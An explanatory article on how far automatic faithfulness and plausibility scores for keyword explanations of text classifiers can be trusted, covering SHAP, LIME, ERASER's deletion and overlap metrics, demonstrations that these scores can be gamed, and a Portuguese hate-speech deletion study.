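# How far to trust automatic faithfulness and plausibility scores for keyword explanations

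## Keyword explanations and the two properties that are scored

A keyword explanation is a list of words from a text, offered as the reason for a model's output. If a model labels a film review as positive, the list might be "best" and "unpredictable". Developers use these lists to look for faults in a model, and organisations use them to account for a decision after something has gone wrong. Judging whether a list is good is harder than producing one. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, found no consensus on how to measure the quality of explanations. They also found that researchers who work on text rarely test explanations in the setting where people will use them, because such trials take too long. An automatic score, which a formula calculates from the list, is a faster substitute.

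These scores are meant to measure faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely it matches the explanation they would give themselves.

### From a text to a probability

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, and usually gives each class a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show how logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, classifies a film review. The classifier first represents the review as six numbers, including the count of positive words (3) and the count of negative words (2). It multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, which is 2.5 for positive words and −5.0 for negative ones, then adds the products and a constant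 to get 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.70, so the review is positive with probability 0.70 and negative with probability 0.30.

With three or more classes, the classifier computes a total for each class, and a function called softmax converts the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. A large language model picks its next word in much the same way, with every word in its vocabulary as a class.

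The film review classifier needs no explanation method, because each word's effect can be read from its weight. Its positive words added 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 to the total and its negative words took away 10. A neural network is more like many such classifiers stacked on top of each other, so a word's effect depends on the words around it and can't be read from a single weight. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its correct label is negative, but the model gives that label a probability of only 0.18. Guessing that "handsome" misled the model assumes that the model goes wrong in the way a person would.

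### Two ways to get keywords

The older way to produce a keyword explanation starts with a feature attribution, which gives each input word a number for how much it contributed to the output. The k words with the highest numbers become the explanation. This loses information, including how far apart the numbers were and which words counted against the answer.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average output when none of the words are known, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A word's effect can depend on when it is added, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose a model gives the review "not good" a 0.2 probability of being positive, and that this probability would be 0.5 with neither word known, 0.4 with only "not"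 known, and 0.9 with only "good" known.

| Order in which the words come in | Effect of "not" | Effect of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| "good", then "not" | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The two averages add up to −0.3, the change from 0.5 to 0.2. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only this average meets three conditions they considered desirable, including that the contributions add up correctly. The number of word combinations doubles with every extra word, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Most models cannot process a text with gaps in it, so someone has to choose what replaces an absent word.

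LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) also alters the input and observes the output. It deletes random sets of words, records the model's probability for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model may use only a set number of words, and these form the keyword list. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model being explained behaves very non-linearly even close to the original text, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

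Gradient times input needs access to the inside of the network. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if an input changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a rough estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. Words enter a network as embeddings, which are vectors that are similar for words with similar uses. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) therefore defines a word's attribution as the dot product of its embedding and the gradient.

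The estimate is exact for the total in the film review classifier, where the gradient for positive words is 2.5, the input is 3, and the product is the same 7.5. In a deep network, the estimate extends a straight line from a single point and can be far off. A unit that is switched off has a gradient of zero, even when its being off affects the result. The method's advantage is speed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one forward pass and one backward pass through the network cover every input at once, whereas methods that remove inputs need a new run for each removal.

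These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). An attribution is therefore an unreliable standard for judging other explanations.

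The newer way to get a keyword explanation is to ask a language model which words led to its answer. This self-explanation needs no access to the model's internals and no repeated runs. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that it describes how the model reached its answer. They argue that the model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer, with no separate record of that process. Asking for an explanation may even change the answer.

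### One property without the other

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts not used in training. However, LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could easily have relied on it.

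For this classifier, the list "Posting, Host, Re" is faithful but implausible. The list "God, belief, church" would have seemed plausible to most readers, but it would have been unfaithful and would have hidden the fault. The odd list is the useful one here because it shows the developer that the data needs cleaning. The evidence for its faithfulness is the count in the training data, not how the list looks.

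When a model relies on the same things people do, a faithful explanation of it is also plausible. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that a faithful explanation can otherwise be implausible. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, simple enough that its true workings are visible, and changed its weights so that one pixel in the top left corner made the largest contribution for every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%. They then scored the pixels' actual contributions as an explanation, using the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies on the object in the picture. The score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was as faithful after the change as before.

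A claim that an explanation is faithful has to specify which output it explains. In this experiment, the altered pixel raised the total for every class by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The explanation is therefore faithful to the totals, but it highlights a pixel that had no effect on the classifier's choice of a 7 over a 1.

### Why people should not grade faithfulness

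Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing the two properties, and argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People cannot see what the model did, and if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. When they approve of a list of words, they are reporting that it fits their own idea of the task, which is plausibility. For the same reason, people cannot write a set of correct answers for testing faithfulness.

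They also rule out using the task's correct labels in the test. An explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes too, and a test based on what the model should have done tends to reward explanations that people find sensible.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing explanations by whether they help people do their jobs better. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look reasonable, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was false. That might be acceptable for some purposes, but not in a courtroom. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation is the model's real reason.

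The argument is sound, but it covers only judgement by eye. A researcher who has built a model to follow a known rule knows what it did. People can also take part without giving an opinion. They are shown the input and the explanation and asked to predict the model's output, and their prediction is checked against the actual output. Jacovi and Goldberg list this test among the existing ways of testing faithfulness.

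### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people cannot grade faithfulness, a test needs some proxy for the model's hidden reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests then in use and found that they relied on three assumptions, usually unstated.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently must therefore be unfaithful. This is a strong demand, because two networks can presumably reach the same predictions in different ways, just as two people can get the same sum right by different methods. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a further difficulty with language models, which can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, so a single run provides little evidence.

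The prediction assumption is like the model assumption but compares inputs instead of models. It holds that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A tester can change the input slightly and, if the output stays about the same, check whether the explanation does too. This test is better at showing that a method is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful, which would take an enormous number of checks. It also suits images better than text, since a word can't be changed by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can. With language models, even "similar" is hard to define, because removing a comma can change the answer.

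Deletion tests rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. If the keywords drove the output, removing them should change it and keeping only them should preserve it. Comprehensiveness measures the first effect and sufficiency the second. The phrase "not good" violates independence, since in the worked example "good" raised the probability by 0.4 when added alone but lowered it by 0.2 when added after "not". Jacovi and Goldberg say in a footnote that they do not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption, only that parts of the literature use it.

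Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three assumptions fail for language models explaining themselves. They reject linearity because such a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that carries sentiment is removed from the text, by falling back on what it learned in training. They admit that if the output does not change when the named words are removed, the test may be unsuitable or the words may never have been the reason for the prediction.

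Any explanation shorter than the model itself loses information, so a critic can always find an input where it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg saw little use in more such counterexamples and asked for degrees of faithfulness, reported for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. It notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary from task to task.

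### Cosine similarity and its two jobs

Many comparisons in this field come down to one formula. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if one attribution method gives the words of a three-word text the values (3, 1, 0) and another gives them (1, 3, 0), the dot product is 3×1 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 6. Each vector has length √(9 + 1 + 0) = √10, so the product of the lengths is 10 and the cosine is 6/10 = 0.6.

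Whether 0.6 is good agreement depends on how the keywords will be used, because the two methods choose different top words but the same top two. The score does not depend on the length of the vectors, so (30, 10, 0) would also score 0.6 against (1, 3, 0), even though it assigns the words ten times the effect that (3, 1, 0) does.

Researchers use the cosine formula for two largely unrelated purposes, one of which is comparing embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin call the cosine the standard way to measure similarity of meaning between words, sentences or documents. They illustrate this with a simple embedding that represents a word by counts of the words that occur near it in Wikipedia. With only the counts for "computer", "data" and "pie", the cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. Comparing the embedding of a model's keywords with the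 embedding of a person's keywords measures plausibility, because the calculation does not use the model's behaviour.

Cosine similarity is also used to assess faithfulness by comparing attribution vectors, as in the example that gave 0.6. The reasoning is that if a trusted attribution method such as SHAP gives the words nearly the same relative weights as the explanation does, the explanation probably reflects the model. This inference is at most as reliable as SHAP itself. To interpret "cosine similarity 0.8" in a paper, a reader needs to know which vectors were compared.

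### Repeatability and validity

In measurement theory, a score is repeatable if measuring the same thing again gives the same result, and valid if it measures the property it is named after.

Repeatability is the easier one to check. LIME draws random samples and language models vary from run to run, so one can score an explanation several times and look at the spread. A score that varies widely cannot distinguish two explanations unless someone averages it over many runs. But a repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Counting the letters in the keywords would give the same answer every time and would be worthless as a measure of faithfulness. Wang and Wang give the example of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without consulting the classifier. It would score high in the Pointing Game every time, because outlines lie on objects.

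Plausibility scores have a similar problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may spot faulty reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing, and that hate speech annotators differ in both their labels and their reasons. A score that compares keywords with one annotator's choices will be the same every time, but it may still be a poor measure of what people in general find convincing.

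Deletion does not guarantee validity either, even though it tests the model directly. Wang and Wang masked the pixels of photographs in the order of importance given by Grad-CAM, an attribution method for images, and then in a random order. Under this test, the better explanation is the one whose masking disrupts the classifier more, so the random order ranked above Grad-CAM. This is probably because random masking leaves holes that spoil the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's pixels sit together in one patch. Repeating the test would only produce the same wrong ranking.

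## ERASER: deletion scores and overlap with human highlights

Many studies that score keyword explanations take their formulas from *ERASER*, a benchmark (a shared set of data and tests) for models that classify texts and give reasons. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built it from seven existing datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each correct label. They proposed deletion scores to measure faithfulness and overlap with the human highlights to measure plausibility. These formulas became a standard, although DeYoung, Jain and colleagues did not claim they were the best possible scores and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

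### Where the highlights came from

The seven tasks differ widely. In Movie Reviews, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. In FEVER, it checks a claim against Wikipedia, and in e-SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ and MultiRC, it answers questions about a passage, and in CoS-E, it answers multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In Evidence Inference, it reads a clinical trial report and decides whether a treatment had an effect. The texts average about 16 words in e-SNLI and almost 4,800 in Evidence Inference.

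Annotation rules differed between datasets. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral. In several other datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the label and could leave the rest unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in part of the data. Two fluent English speakers marked 200 film reviews, taking about five minutes on each. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, taking about 31 minutes on each, and three crowd workers marked each of 199 BoolQ passages.

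Annotators highlighted much more text when told to mark everything. In the film reviews set aside for validation, the original highlights cover 7.45% of the text, while the exhaustive ones, which exist for a third as many reviews, cover 19.10%. A keyword that counts as correct against the exhaustive highlights may therefore count as a mistake against the original ones.

### Deleting the keywords, or everything else

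Both deletion scores start from the probability that the model gives its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the keywords)

sufficiency = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | keywords alone)

In an invented example, a classifier gives "They are repulsive human beings" a 0.90 probability of being "offensive". Explanation A consists of one word, "repulsive". Without that word the probability is 0.25, so A's comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. With only that word the probability is 0.80, so A's sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, where lower is better. Explanation B consists of "human" and "beings". Deleting them leaves "They are repulsive", and the probability is still 0.85, so B's comprehensiveness is only 0.05.

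Comprehensiveness can be low even when the keywords are important. In "They are repulsive, disgusting human beings", deleting "repulsive" might change very little, because "disgusting" would be enough on its own. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give a real example in which a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks but the annotator had marked only one. Keeping only the marked words preserved the model's prediction completely, but deleting them lowered its probability by just 0.001. The two deletion scores can therefore conflict, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that they can even rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

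Either score can also be negative. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) scored several classifiers on a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, and one had an average sufficiency of −0.082. On average, that classifier was more confident when given only the keywords than when given the whole post, presumably because the other words pointed towards a different class.

The scores also depend on how the model treats an empty text. Carton and colleagues describe a harmless comment in which the annotator had marked nothing. Their classifier answered "no attack" even for an empty text, so this empty explanation had nearly perfect sufficiency and a comprehensiveness of zero. They proposed rescaling both scores by the model's response to an empty text, and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses such normalised scores for judgments of the European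 Court of Human Rights.

### Averaging over several list lengths

Scoring a feature attribution requires choosing how many of its top words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. Mathew and colleagues did the same and arrived at five words, which is reasonable for posts that average 23 words. In the invented example, however, five words are the whole sentence, so every explanation would get the same score.

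ERASER's alternative is to delete words in several steps, from the most important down, and average the results. The name for this average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If one plots the model's probability against the number of deleted words, a good ranking makes the curve drop early and leaves a large area above it. With K steps, the formula for comprehensiveness is:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σ [P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without the words up to step k)], for k = 0, 1, ..., K

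Step 0 is the untouched text and adds nothing to the sum. ERASER's other five steps delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The example sentence is too short for percentages, so suppose there are three steps that each delete one more word. The classifier gives 0.88 when "beings" is deleted, 0.20 when "repulsive" is deleted too, and 0.15 when all three words are deleted.

| Ranking | Fall after one, two and three deletions | AOPC |
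|---|---|---|
| repulsive, beings, human | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | 2.10 / 4 = 0.525 |
| beings, human, repulsive | 0.02, 0.05, 0.75 | 0.82 / 4 = 0.205 |

Following either ranking eventually deletes the same three words. The first ranking scores higher because the decisive word is at the top, a difference that a single score for the three-word list would not show.

AOPC values depend on the choice of steps. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit that calculates these scores for any classifier in a popular software library. It first discards the words that counted against the answer, then averages over ten steps from 10% to 100% of the remaining words. ERASER stops at half the text, so AOPC values from the two are not comparable.

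### Counting shared words

The overlap scores ignore the model and compare its keywords with a human highlight. Suppose that the annotator marked "repulsive human beings" in the example. Precision is the share of the keywords that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that appear among the keywords. Token F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

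Explanation A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Explanation B also has a precision of 1, but its recall is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8.

Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in either list. It is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. For a single text, IOU adds nothing to token F1, because F1 always equals 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU). ERASER instead counts a keyword passage as a match if its IOU with a highlight is above 0.5, then calculates an F1 score from the matches, called IOU F1. If the text has only one highlight, A gets 0 and B gets 1, although B shares only one more word with the highlight than A does.

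The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is for attributions that rank all the words. The curve plots precision against recall for the top word alone, then again as each of the other words is added in order. The area is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked word. Both rankings in the AOPC example get an AUPRC of 1 if "They" and "are" come last, because the order among the marked words doesn't affect the score.

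| Score | A: "repulsive" | B: "human", "beings" |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Token F1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| IOU | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| IOU F1 | 0 | 1 |

A gets the better deletion score, and B gets the better overlap scores. B does well on overlap because token F1 counts every marked word equally, and the annotator marked the whole phrase around the one word that matters. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility doesn't explain the split, because B isn't plausible. Hardly anyone would give "human beings" as the reason the sentence is offensive.

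### The same disagreement in published results

DeYoung and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared methods of ranking words for one film review classifier. One method ranked words by attention weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its representations of the words before adding them up.

| Ranking of words by | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
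| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 |

The words attention highlighted overlapped most with human highlights, but deleting the words LIME highlighted changed the output most. The classifier was the same throughout, so differences between models cannot explain why the two rankings differed. In e-SNLI, however, LIME came first on both scores.

In CoS-E, the random rankings reached an AUPRC of 0.594, higher than LIME's 0.544, so a value that looks respectable can be no better than chance. In BoolQ, the classifier was poor and no ranking had a comprehensiveness above 0.028, so deletion scores give little basis for choosing among the rankings.

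Mathew and colleagues also found that the top scorer on token F1 was not the top scorer on comprehensiveness. The highest token F1, 0.506, came from a network they had trained to attend to the words people marked, and its comprehensiveness was 0.281. Another network had the highest comprehensiveness, 0.500, and a token F1 of 0.452. This is weaker evidence than ERASER's, because changing the network can change a deletion score even if the keywords stay the same.

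When language models name their own evidence, its overlap with human highlights can rise while comprehensiveness falls. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave two models texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali and asked for explanations in either the same language or English. The models copied their evidence from the original text in both cases. Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, but token F1 rose in 16 of them. For one model on Hindi e-SNLI, comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 to 0.461 while token F1 rose from 0.417 to 0.467, so a developer who looked only at overlap would have concluded that the explanations had improved.

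### What overlap captures and what it misses

Banerjee and colleagues asked bilingual annotators how convincing they found the models' explanations, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with token F1, a measure of overlap. This is indirect support for using overlap to judge keywords, because the annotators saw the written explanation and not the copied evidence.

One weakness is that the score depends on how much text a person likes to mark. If the annotator in the example had marked only "repulsive", A's token F1 would be 1 and B's would be 0. Banerjee and colleagues describe a real case in which a model checked the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. Its evidence was only the Arabic words for "its capital is Cairo", and masking them changed its answer to "not enough information". The human highlight also included the statement that Egypt is a country in North Africa, so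 the model's shorter, more exact evidence had a token F1 of 0.33.

A text can also have several good highlights. In ERASER, the average token F1 between one annotator and the reference highlights ranged from 0.62 in BoolQ to 0.87 in FEVER. Some of these figures are inflated because the reference in three datasets was a majority vote that included the annotator's own highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators with each other on two hate speech datasets. The average IOU was 0.35 in one, apparently the English HateXplain, and 0.67 in the other, which is in Portuguese. By the conversion above, an IOU of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52. It makes little sense to require a model to agree with an annotator more closely than a second annotator does.

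Some of this disagreement is about the label. People who think a post is harmless will not mark the same words as people who think it is hateful. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) therefore compares different annotator groups' highlights only on texts where all the groups chose the same label. A majority vote on each word hides such differences and can produce a highlight that no individual annotator chose.

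Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to tests based on correct labels also applies to overlap, because human highlights justify the correct label even when the model chose another. Attanasio and colleagues use the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.92. SHAP gave each "great" the highest contribution, 0.35, and its ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.41. LIME ranked "nap" first and gave both uses of "great" negative scores, and its ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.01. The correct label is negative, and a person justifying it would probably highlight "nap". LIME's mistaken explanation would then score higher on overlap than SHAP's, and the developer would not find out that the classifier reacts to "great" regardless of context.

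*UNIREX* (2021) reports the same problem in a user study where people guessed a model's predicted label from its keywords. One method had high AUPRC and token F1, but people guessed very badly from its keywords. The keywords resembled the human highlights for the correct label, but the model had often predicted the other label.

Carton and colleagues calculated deletion scores for the human highlights themselves on six datasets. If highlights were a good standard for what models rely on, these scores should have been high. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, average comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for a much simpler classifier. In one e-SNLI example, annotators marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences contradict each other. Those words are a good reason, but the model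 could not reach the same answer from them alone.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to optimise it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that this can easily happen to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They raised both scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary texts.

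Their method relies on the fact that a text with holes in it does not look like an ordinary text, and neither does a bare list of keywords. They trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise which of these it was seeing and which class the keywords supported. With two classes, that makes five cases. They then wrapped the original classifier in a program that acts on the detector's verdict:

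- For an ordinary text, the program returns the original classifier's probabilities.
- For bare keywords that support a class, it gives that class a probability of 1.
- For a text that has lost its keywords for a class, it gives that class a probability of 0.

Explanation B shows the effect. The program would detect that "They are repulsive" is a text with its keywords removed and return 0 instead of 0.85. B's comprehensiveness would rise from 0.05 to 0.90, although the full sentence would get the same probability as before and B would still contain the wrong words.

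Hsia and colleagues tried this with four sources of keywords, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real text. The table gives comprehensiveness before and after they added the program.

| Source of keywords | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
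| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifiers' accuracy on full texts did not change. With the program in place, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real method had scored without it. The figures for random words are identical in the two datasets, so one pair may be a copying error, but the other rows show the same large increase.

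Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. The film review classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the keywords, so sufficiency had little room to improve. Comprehensiveness had much more room because the classifier was still 77.7% confident without the keywords.

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness explains why the trick works so well:

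comprehensiveness − sufficiency = P(answer | keywords alone) − P(answer | text without the keywords)

The probability for the full text cancels out, so the difference depends only on two altered texts that would never occur in normal use. Its maximum is 1. The program raised the average difference from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. For LIME on BoolQ, it reached 1.00.

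A natural fix, proposed earlier as EVAL-X, is to train a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and check whether it can recover the label from the keywords. The aim is to catch keywords that merely encode the model's answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues also got past this test. They took the classifier's prediction for a film review and picked the ten words in the review most typical of that label in the training data, using nothing else from the classifier. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time on these keywords, close enough to the classifier's own 92.5% to count as a pass.

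Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, since raising them need not improve any explanation. That seems right for comparisons between models, especially if the developers know how the scoring will work. A model might even learn by accident to treat texts with missing words differently, if its training included such texts. The experiment is less relevant to comparing two keyword lists on one unaltered classifier, as ERASER's table for film reviews does. Even an unaltered classifier, though, may react to the unnaturalness of the text rather than to the loss of those particular words.

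### The scores in recent work

Researchers still use these scores, but often alter them and keep the old names. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark for hate speech in several languages, replaces the top five words with a placeholder instead of deleting them. Banerjee and colleagues count how often the predicted class changes and ignore changes in probability that leave the class the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does the same and averages over keyword lists of different lengths.

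The differences are most confusing for sufficiency, where even the direction varies. Explanation A, which lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 when only its keyword remained, would get four different values:

| Formula used by | What it measures | Value for A | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | Fall in probability | 0.10 | Lower |
| Hsia and colleagues | The same fall with its sign reversed | −0.10 | Higher |
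| Carton and colleagues | 1 minus the fall, with negative falls set to 0 | 0.90 | Higher |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Whether the predicted class stays the same | 1 | Higher |

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that compares eight attribution methods. It keeps IOU F1, token F1 and AUPRC, but replaces the two deletion scores with "soft" versions because earlier research had found complete deletion inaccurate. A soft score weakens each word by an amount that depends on its attribution. In the version that Muscato and colleagues describe, a word with an importance of 0.8 keeps 20% of its embedding for comprehensiveness and 80% for sufficiency. A word disappears entirely only if its importance is 1 for comprehensiveness or 0 for sufficiency.

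On film reviews, SHAP came first on all three overlap scores in EvalxNLP, with a token F1 of 0.316 against 0.293 to 0.297 for the other seven methods. The plain gradient came first on both soft scores, with a soft comprehensiveness of 0.251 against SHAP's 0.118. Dhaini and colleagues write that DeepLIFT did particularly well on the soft scores, but it came second to last on soft comprehensiveness in their table, at 0.095. DeepLIFT did come first on a third faithfulness score, and LIME came first on a fourth, so which method looked most faithful depended on the score.

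It is also unclear whether the soft scores measure the same thing as the originals. Muscato and colleagues calculated both for about ten versions of their hate speech classifiers. The correlation between ordinary and soft comprehensiveness was 0.41 on the English data and 0.01 on the Portuguese data. For sufficiency, the correlations were −0.46 and −0.21. About ten versions are too few for a precise estimate, but two measures of the same property should correlate much more strongly.

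## Removing keywords from Portuguese hate speech

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026) used a cruder deletion score than comprehensiveness. They deleted keywords from every comment in a test set and recorded how much worse the classifier became at telling offensive comments from harmless ones. They concluded that SHAP and LIME find more faithful keywords than human annotators or language models. Their score needs no human highlights, so it suits languages with few of them, such as Portuguese.

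The experiment gives good evidence that LIME's keywords beat random words, but much weaker evidence that they beat a language model's own keywords. The second comparison is weaker because of problems that affect many deletion tests.

### The comments and their highlights

The comments come from the dataset in *HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025), which has 3,500 offensive and 3,500 non-offensive comments from the Instagram accounts of Brazilian politicians. The offensive comments average 15.3 words and the others 12.3. Two annotators marked the shortest passages that conveyed the offence, so the non-offensive comments have no marked passages.

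The first annotator marked an average of 7.7 words per comment and the second 5.1. In "Sem noção sobre o Brasil e uma corrupta" (roughly, "clueless about Brazil and a corrupt woman"), the second annotator marked only "corrupta". The two annotators' passages had a Jaccard index (intersection over union) of 0.67. Randomly placed passages of the same lengths still scored 0.49, because the passages cover between a third and a half of a typical offensive comment.

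### Four classifiers and three ways to choose words

Carvalho and colleagues trained two classifiers on 80% of the comments, leaving 1,400 for testing. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both represent a comment as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and ignore word order. The other two classifiers were small language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They were not trained on the comments, only instructed to answer "offensive" or "not offensive".

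For the random forest and XGBoost, the keywords came from SHAP, LIME, the two annotators or a random draw. A second random draw excluded every word that either annotator had marked. The language models generated their own keywords. The prompt gave each model the label it had just assigned and asked which words justified it, in order of importance.

For SHAP and LIME, the researchers tried three rules for how many words to delete:

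- **Top-K** deletes the K highest-ranked words, with K set to 1, 3, 5 or 7.
- **Top-W** deletes words as long as their attributions add up to no more than W.
- **Min-W** deletes every word with an attribution of at least W.

They then calculated two scores from the classifier's F1, which combines its precision and recall in labelling comments. PerfDiff is the fall in F1 after the deletion, and a larger fall is meant to indicate a more faithful explanation. RandomDiff is the distance between the new F1 and 0.50, which they treat as the score for guessing, and a smaller distance is better. For SHAP, LIME and the random words, the table shows the setting with the lowest F1, and for the language models it shows the words-only prompt.

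| Classifier (F1 before) | Source of deleted words | F1 after | PerfDiff | RandomDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (0.79) | SHAP | 0.40 | 39 points | 10 points |
| | LIME | 0.51 | 28 | 1 |
| | Human highlights | 0.54 | 25 | 4 |
| | Random words | 0.60 | 19 | 10 |
| | Random unmarked words | 0.65 | 14 | 15 |
| XGBoost (0.79) | SHAP | 0.42 | 37 | 8 |
| | LIME | 0.51 | 28 | 1 |
| | Human highlights | 0.52 | 27 | 2 |
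| | Random words | 0.61 | 18 | 11 |
| | Random unmarked words | 0.64 | 15 | 14 |
| Llama 3 (0.82) | Its own keywords | 0.61 | 21 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 (0.87) | Its own keywords | 0.65 | 22 | 15 |

The cleanest comparison is between LIME and random words on the random forest. Deleting LIME's seven words lowered the classifier's F1 by nine points more than deleting seven random words. Chance could move an F1 based on 1,400 comments by only two or three points, so LIME had evidently found words that this classifier used.

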